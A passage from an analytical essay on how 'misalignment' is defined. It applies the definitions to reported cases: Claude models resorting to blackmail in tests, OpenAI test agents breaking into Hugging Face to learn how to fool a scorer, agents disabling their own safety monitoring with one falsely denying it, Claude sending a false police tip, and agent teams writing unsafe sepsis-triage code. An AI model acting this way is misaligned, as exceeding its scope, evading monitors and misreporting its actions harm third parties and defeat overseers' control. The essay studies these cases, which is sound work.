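They then tried different kinds of further training on Claude Sonnet 4, which had taken the harmful option in 22% of tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples of refusing in very similar situations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included careful ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more of these examples to about 1%. Training on conversations in which Claude advised users about their ethical dilemmas worked just as well with a twenty-eighth as much text, although these conversations were much less like the tests.

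The advice also improved Claude's behaviour in a broader audit. Training on situations like the tests carried over less well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. Developers who train a model on cases resembling a test may therefore get a good score and lose a way of detecting the problem. These results come from one company and mostly from its smaller models, and the researchers can't fully explain why some methods worked better than others.

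### A finer division

*A misalignment taxonomy* keeps the outer and inner headings but divides them into seven causes of misalignment, which can overlap. It also adds "human misalignment", for cases where the developers' intended goal is wrong.

| Cause | Heading | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Precocious | Inner | A partly trained AI with a wrong goal realises this and protects the goal from further training |
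| Perfect-correlate | Inner | The AI learns to pursue something that always accompanied the real objective in training |
| Gradient | Inner | The method for adjusting the AI pushes it in a biased direction |
| Overfit | Inner | The AI's abilities carry over to new situations, but its goals do not |
| Underfit | Inner | The AI misbehaves even in training, perhaps too subtly for anyone to notice |
| Capabilities-based | Outer | Rewards for ability override alignment training |
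| Volition-based | Outer | Limits on the graders, such as too little time or knowledge, lead them to reward the wrong thing |
| Human | Neither | The developers intend the wrong goal |

Both versions of the farm story are inner failures in this taxonomy, but they may have different causes. The short version could be perfect-correlate misalignment, since the programmers accepted every useful change and no others during training. The longer one could be precocious misalignment, if the AI formed its plan partway through training and wrote useful code to protect that plan. Claude's blackmail looks most like overfit misalignment, for which the taxonomy's remedies include more training examples.

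Readers still disagreed about the headings. One thought gradient misalignment was definitely outer, and the taxonomy's author conceded that it wasn't obvious where it belonged. Another point raised in the discussion was that any failure to generalise could be described as a failure to specify the right training. But developers who find that their training method is biased have to correct it the same way, whichever heading the failure is put under.

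## How the definitions judge recent AI behaviour

Companies now have to decide, sometimes within weeks of a failure, whether something their AI system did was misalignment. Most of the definitions they use are not the ones theorists have argued about, and academic papers contain no agreed alternative.

### What researchers mean by value alignment

In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues reviewed 172 papers published by November 2023, nearly all from computer science. Some papers gave no definition of value alignment, and the definitions in the rest were "diverse and often shallow". Some define it as coordinating objective functions, one defines it in terms of which norms people prefer, and others set a broad goal without indicating how to reach it. Authors also use "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably for the target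 of alignment, although these can differ, as they did when Nina asked for an alarm.

The review by McKinlay and colleagues required papers to define the term, so it doesn't show what share of papers do. They accepted indirect definitions, such as a proposed method that implies what would count as success, but still name three papers that lack a definition. A sample chosen without this requirement would probably include a larger share of such papers.

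Their own proposal is that value alignment is an ongoing process, in which people and AI agents identify values, put them into practice and correct course as circumstances change. For example, a recommender system may suit someone who wants entertainment but stop suiting that person if they later decide to protect their mental health. This is a good reason to put a date on any verdict about whether a system is aligned. But defining alignment as a process is awkward, because a company could follow every step diligently and still end up with a system it would be afraid to switch on. The definition doesn't specify what the system must be like for the process to have worked.

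### What companies and governments mean by misalignment

OpenAI runs a monitor that reviews what agents think and do and can stop a conversation. According to *Misalignment monitoring*, the monitor checks whether an agent is "properly interpreting the user's instructions" in consequential situations, such as transferring sensitive data. An agent that honestly misreads its instructions can therefore set off a misalignment monitor. Under Christiano's definition the same agent is aligned, like the assistant in his example who mistakenly buys apples for someone who wants oranges.

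Google DeepMind's definition is closer to Christiano's. Its 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* uses "misalignment" for when a system knowingly causes harm its developer didn't intend, and "mistakes" for harm the system didn't foresee. The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned from a large group of scientists, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both defined alignment more broadly in 2025, in terms of human intentions or values. That wording doesn't settle whether the burglar's assistant is aligned, because it follows one human's intentions but violates most people's values.

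Anthropic's October 2026 report on its own incidents is titled *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Großmann finds a similar standard in a framework OpenAI published in September 2026 and in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside evaluator's report on an OpenAI incident. As he summarises them, unauthorised, deceptive or otherwise unintended behaviour is misalignment whether or not it causes harm.

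| Source | What counts as misalignment | Closest kind of definition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, monitoring | Misinterpreting the user's instructions | By intent, but honest misreadings count too |
| Google DeepMind | Knowingly causing harm the developer didn't intend | By intent, with harm added |
| Anthropic, October report | "Unintended" actions | Mixed: conduct compared with intentions |
| OpenAI's framework and METR | Unauthorised, deceptive or otherwise unintended behaviour | Mixed: conduct compared with intentions |
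| International AI Safety Report and EU code | Conflict with human intentions or values | By intent or by relation to humans |

The mixed definitions apply to what a system did, as friendliness does, but compare it with what somebody intended, as Christiano's definition does. This suits a company that has to report an incident quickly, because the company can establish that an action was unauthorised long before it knows why the system took it. None of these definitions depends on whether the fault lay in the reward or in what the model learned from it.

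OpenAI has also distinguished misalignment in an incident from misalignment in a model. In a post on X quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, the company called for standards on sharing "misalignment incidents, not just misalignment properties of our models". A model could be involved in a misalignment incident and behave well in nearly every other conversation, so judging the incident does not settle whether the model is misaligned.

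### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Each agent was taking a cybersecurity test in which it had to retrieve a hidden piece of data by exploiting one specified weakness in a program. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be exploited that way, so many agents had an impossible task. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face.

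The instructions clearly limited agents to the specified weakness, and an agent would fail if it used any other route. The agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden data without solving the task, but they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject the answer. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. But OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answer.

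Many of the agents knew they were going too far. One noted that attacking outside systems was "outside intended scope", then reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. This agent was fairly clearly misaligned under Christiano's definition. It understood what OpenAI wanted and acted against it, so it was not trying to do what OpenAI wanted.

The agents had a possible excuse, which is that they may have taken requests from one another as instructions. A researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained them to cooperate with other agents in some cases. But an agent that calls an action out of scope has already recognised whose limits it is exceeding. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated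 to deceive humans. That makes the episode a little less alarming, but the agents still fail Christiano's definition, because they expected the scorer to enforce OpenAI's rules and set out to defeat it.

The evidence about motive is weaker because the investigators had to rely on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, which were very long. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and couldn't rule out that it was deceptive. But reading the transcripts too charitably would tend to make the attackers' motives look better than they were, so this error is unlikely to have produced the verdict.

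The verdict applies to individual agents rather than to the model. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for some hours, over 90% quickly joined the attack, but at least one decided it was malicious and refused. Most of the agents were copies of a single internal research model, so the same model can produce one agent that is aligned with OpenAI and another that isn't.

The attack was also misaligned if judged by its outcome. The agents gained access to the servers of Hugging Face, which had never agreed to take part in the test. Assessing the damage was outside METR's remit, but nobody would have expected the attack to benefit the company.

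The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the failure can't be classed as outer or inner. If OpenAI rewarded agents for passing tests by cheating, the reward was wrong and outer alignment failed. If it rewarded only honest passes but the agents learned to pursue a pass by any means, inner alignment failed. Either way, the agents were misaligned under the definition that Shen and colleagues adopt, which requires both objectives to be right, because they were skilfully pursuing something bad. They were also misaligned under Hubinger's version of intent alignment, because their apparent goal was a passing score, and pursuing that goal perfectly would involve breaking into any computer that helped them pass.

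### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that the company said the cause could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

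"Over-persistence" could describe two different kinds of agent. Suppose an office manager tells two cleaners to switch everything off before they leave, and both switch off the burglar alarm. One assumes that "everything" includes the alarm, while the other suspects that it doesn't but wants to finish and go home. Both took a routine instruction too far, but only the first was trying to do what the manager wanted, as Christiano's definition requires. Whether OpenAI's agents meet that definition therefore depends on whether they misunderstood what was wanted or didn't care, which is still unsettled.

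The false denial is some evidence against the innocent explanation. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that before hearing about the denial we think an honest misunderstanding is 80% likely. Suppose also that an agent which misunderstood would falsely deny its action 10% of the time, perhaps because it had lost track of what it did, while one that knowingly overstepped would do so 60% of the time. The chance of an honest misunderstanding then falls to

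$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.6} = 40\%.$$

The result depends heavily on the two rates of denial, which researchers could estimate by repeatedly putting agents in similar situations. They could also check the excuse by asking the same model, in a separate conversation, whether the instruction permits anyone to touch the monitoring.

The denial needs a separate judgement, because an agent can make an honest mistake and then lie to cover it up. If this agent knew its answer was false, it was not trying to do what OpenAI wanted when it answered, even if it had been trying to when it weakened the monitoring.

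OpenAI's monitoring standard avoids most of this difficulty. Each cleaner either misinterpreted the instruction or failed to act on a proper interpretation, and an evaluator can object to that without knowing which of them meant well. However, an agent that needs clearer instructions then gets the same label as one that ignores them.

If we judge the agents by outcome, the verdict depends on whether we use the actual outcome or the expected one. If nothing went wrong while the monitoring was weak, they harmed nobody. But monitoring exists for the occasions when something does go wrong, so the action was bad given what anyone could have expected beforehand. If training rewarded the agents for finishing tasks and never penalised them for pushing past a safeguard, the reward was at fault, which would make this an outer alignment failure rather than an inner one. We can't tell whether that happened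 without knowing what OpenAI rewarded.

### A false tip to the police

Also in July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam. It was one of several actions on real websites that Anthropic found when it investigated its evaluations and internal use. In most of those cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

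Anthropic calls these actions unintended, which establishes what Anthropic wanted but not what Claude was trying to do. If Claude thought the website was a mock-up built for a test, it may have invented a tip as its best guess at how to complete the exercise. If it knew that a detective might read the tip, it could hardly have thought that Anthropic wanted the tip sent. Most of the other cases point towards the second explanation, but they don't establish Claude's motive in this one.

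The tip did almost no harm, but Claude can't take credit for the spam filter that stopped it. A false tip about a murder could have wasted detectives' time or led them to an innocent person. Claude looks much worse if we judge it by what could have happened rather than by what did, as does the machine that tosses a coin to decide whether to destroy humanity.

The police objected instead to the delay, calling the two months it took to detect and report the tip "unacceptable". The delay was Anthropic's failure, so it counts as misalignment only if alignment is a property of the company together with its systems.

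| Case | By intent (Christiano) | By outcome | By outer and inner objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Not aligned with OpenAI, for agents that knew it was out of scope | Not aligned | Not aligned, but **unsettled** which objective was at fault |
| Weakened monitoring | **Unsettled**: misunderstanding or disregard | Not aligned by what was foreseeable; by results, depends on what happened meanwhile | **Unsettled** |
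| False police tip | **Unsettled**: depends on whether Claude knew the site was real | Not aligned by what was foreseeable; nearly harmless by results | **Unsettled** |

Records of an agent's reasoning, together with experiments on the same model, could fill the gaps in the intent column. Filling the gaps in the last column would require records of what the developers rewarded, and even then researchers might disagree about how to classify the failure.

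### When the bearer is a team

Hundreds of agents carried out the break-in, but we could judge it one agent at a time because many of them knew they were doing something wrong. A team can also go wrong when no member does anything that looks misaligned. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams built from the same model, using five Anthropic models.

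In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and missing a case is fatal. The instructions asked for a program that catches at least 95% of cases and keeps the average cost to $1,000 or less. No program can do both. If it treats $n$ of the 100 patients in the test, the average cost in dollars is

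$$\frac{4000n + 500(100 - n)}{100} = 500 + 35n.$$

Of the 100 patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of them means treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of $1,445. Keeping to $1,000 means treating at most 14, which would miss at least half the cases. The agents knew about both goals and had to choose between them.

A single agent did the whole job, while in a team, a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. This difference didn't simply grow with ability, since Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on another task. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing its members individually.

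Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. A programmer who writes one part may never run the finished program, and so may never see which patients it would send home. Agents in a group that saw a problem were more likely than a single agent to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as somebody else's job. Having agents review each other's work or talk in a group chat did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with the power to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first.

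Each programmer in such a team may be aligned with the manager in Christiano's sense, because it is trying to do the part the manager gave it. It is harder to say whether the team is aligned with the person who ordered the program. Nobody on the team is trying to let patients die, and the team as a whole may not be trying to do anything, much as Shah doubted that a careless imitation and its oracle shared a single motivation. Outcome alignment is easier to apply here, because the program can be judged by the patients it misses.

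The comparison depends on Srinivasan and colleagues' choice to treat the single agent's balance between safety and cost as the aligned one. The person who set the task asked for both, so a team that kept costs down was also doing part of what that person wanted. Most people would prefer the single agent's balance because a missed case is fatal, but that is a value judgment that the instructions left open.

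The Hugging Face attackers went beyond their assigned task, while the programmers on the sepsis teams stayed too strictly within theirs. A rule that agents should never exceed their scope would have prevented the attack but might make the teams worse. Großmann concludes from research on groups of agents that alignment "does not compose", meaning that aligned parts may not form an aligned whole. He expects the same problem to return when a well-behaved team interacts with other teams, companies and governments. The success of the safety lead suggests he is somewhat too pessimistic about teams, but the safety lead worked in small groups that shared a goal, and society has no manager who can appoint one.

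### When one kind of alignment sets back another

Jha and colleagues argue that conflicts like these are about more than wording. Their three ideals are *task reliability* (doing what developers want on measurable tasks), *social judiciousness* (not worsening harmful trends in society) and *takeover avoidance* (not working towards bad effects in the real world). They claim that the same measure can advance one ideal and set back another.

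Their main example is hallucination, a model's tendency to state falsehoods with confidence. Reducing it should improve social judiciousness by limiting the spread of misinformation. But someone worried about an AI takeover may object, because a model with a more accurate picture of the world is more capable. If it has bad aims, it may be better at evading oversight or at deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities. A gain in reliability can also come with a loss elsewhere. OpenAI's 2025 models o3 and o4-mini were stronger at mathematics than the earlier GPT-4.5 but hallucinated more on one test.

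The first example shows less than it appears to, because reducing a model's hallucinations doesn't give it worse aims. By Jha and colleagues' own definition, a model is misaligned in the takeover sense only if it is optimising for something undesirable, and better knowledge doesn't make it do that. Reducing hallucinations does increase the damage a misaligned model could do. Christiano's distinction between motive and competence fits this case well, since the model becomes more competent while its alignment stays the same.

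Another of their examples is harder to answer. Developers can train a model not to write down objectionable reasoning, which makes its output look better, but the model may learn to hide its intentions without changing them. The October monitoring cases might be a further example, if over-persistence was the cause. Persistence makes an agent better at finishing difficult tasks, but it could also lead the agent to bypass a safeguard. The conflict here concerns the agent's behaviour as well as its capability.

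The strongest objection Jha and colleagues consider is that such conflicts are rare and the ideals mostly support each other. They concede that some measures, such as filtering harmful material out of training data, serve several ideals at once, but reply that even shared tools can hide a disagreement. For example, an auditor may test whether a model can copy itself to other computers when the people who ordered the audit were worried about racial bias. They put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that the ideals are broadly compatible.

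Both sides should bear that burden. A single real conflict is enough to show that the ideals differ, but not that developers often have to choose between them. Jha and colleagues themselves say that how often reducing hallucination increases the abilities a scheming model would need is an open question. Until somebody measures this, the objection remains a reasonable guess about what happens in practice.

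Their recommendations are useful whichever side is right. Researchers should state what they are aligning and with what, and admit when a dispute is about how much speculation to allow. They should separate political aims, such as preventing AI from gradually taking power away from people, from model properties that experiments can test. Conferences should send papers to reviewers who know the relevant ideal. Researchers should also explain to policymakers how the ideals differ, because the EU's AI Act refers to alignment with human intent without distinguishing between them, which gives auditors little guidance on what to test.

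### Splitting the word

Some people would rather split "alignment" into two terms. One proposal uses "aimability" for the ability to point an AI at a chosen goal and "goalcraft" for the work of choosing a good one. Academic papers often make almost the same distinction, calling the two parts "technical" and "normative" alignment.

These terms help prevent a common misunderstanding. Saying that an assistant is "aligned with the burglar" can sound reassuring, but calling it "highly aimable" does not suggest that it is safe. The terms also separate two issues in the sepsis case. Setting two goals that no program could meet together was a failure of goalcraft, which occurred before any agent started work. The difference between the teams and the single agents was a matter of aiming.

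The terms are less helpful for the three incidents. People do not seriously disagree about whether a test should end in a break-in, or whether an AI should send the police false tips, so all three would be failures of aimability. The hardest question to settle in the monitoring cases was whether the agents misunderstood or didn't care, and "aimability" covers both. Bensinger's suggested terms, "intent alignment" and "outcome alignment", work better here because an agent that misunderstood can pass the first and fail the second.

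Any split can also encourage people to work on one half and neglect the other. McKinlay and colleagues found much more research on the technical half, especially on learning rewards, than on the normative half. They report a warning from the philosopher Margit Sutrop that developers may assume the choice of values will need no separate work once the technology is good enough. The separate name "goalcraft" might draw attention to that choice, or it might let engineers treat the choice as another department's job, much as the sepsis programmers treated patient safety.

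Jha and colleagues suggest adding qualifiers to the word "alignment" instead. An experimenter who can't yet study a superhuman AI might study "preference alignment" in present models. This requires that a model has something like preferences and that these are good by some stated standard, so a critic can say which condition is in doubt. In the case of the break-in, one critic might deny that the agents had preferences at all, while another might accept that they did and ask by whose standard those preferences were bad. If both critics disputed only the word "misaligned", they would seem to be making the same objection.
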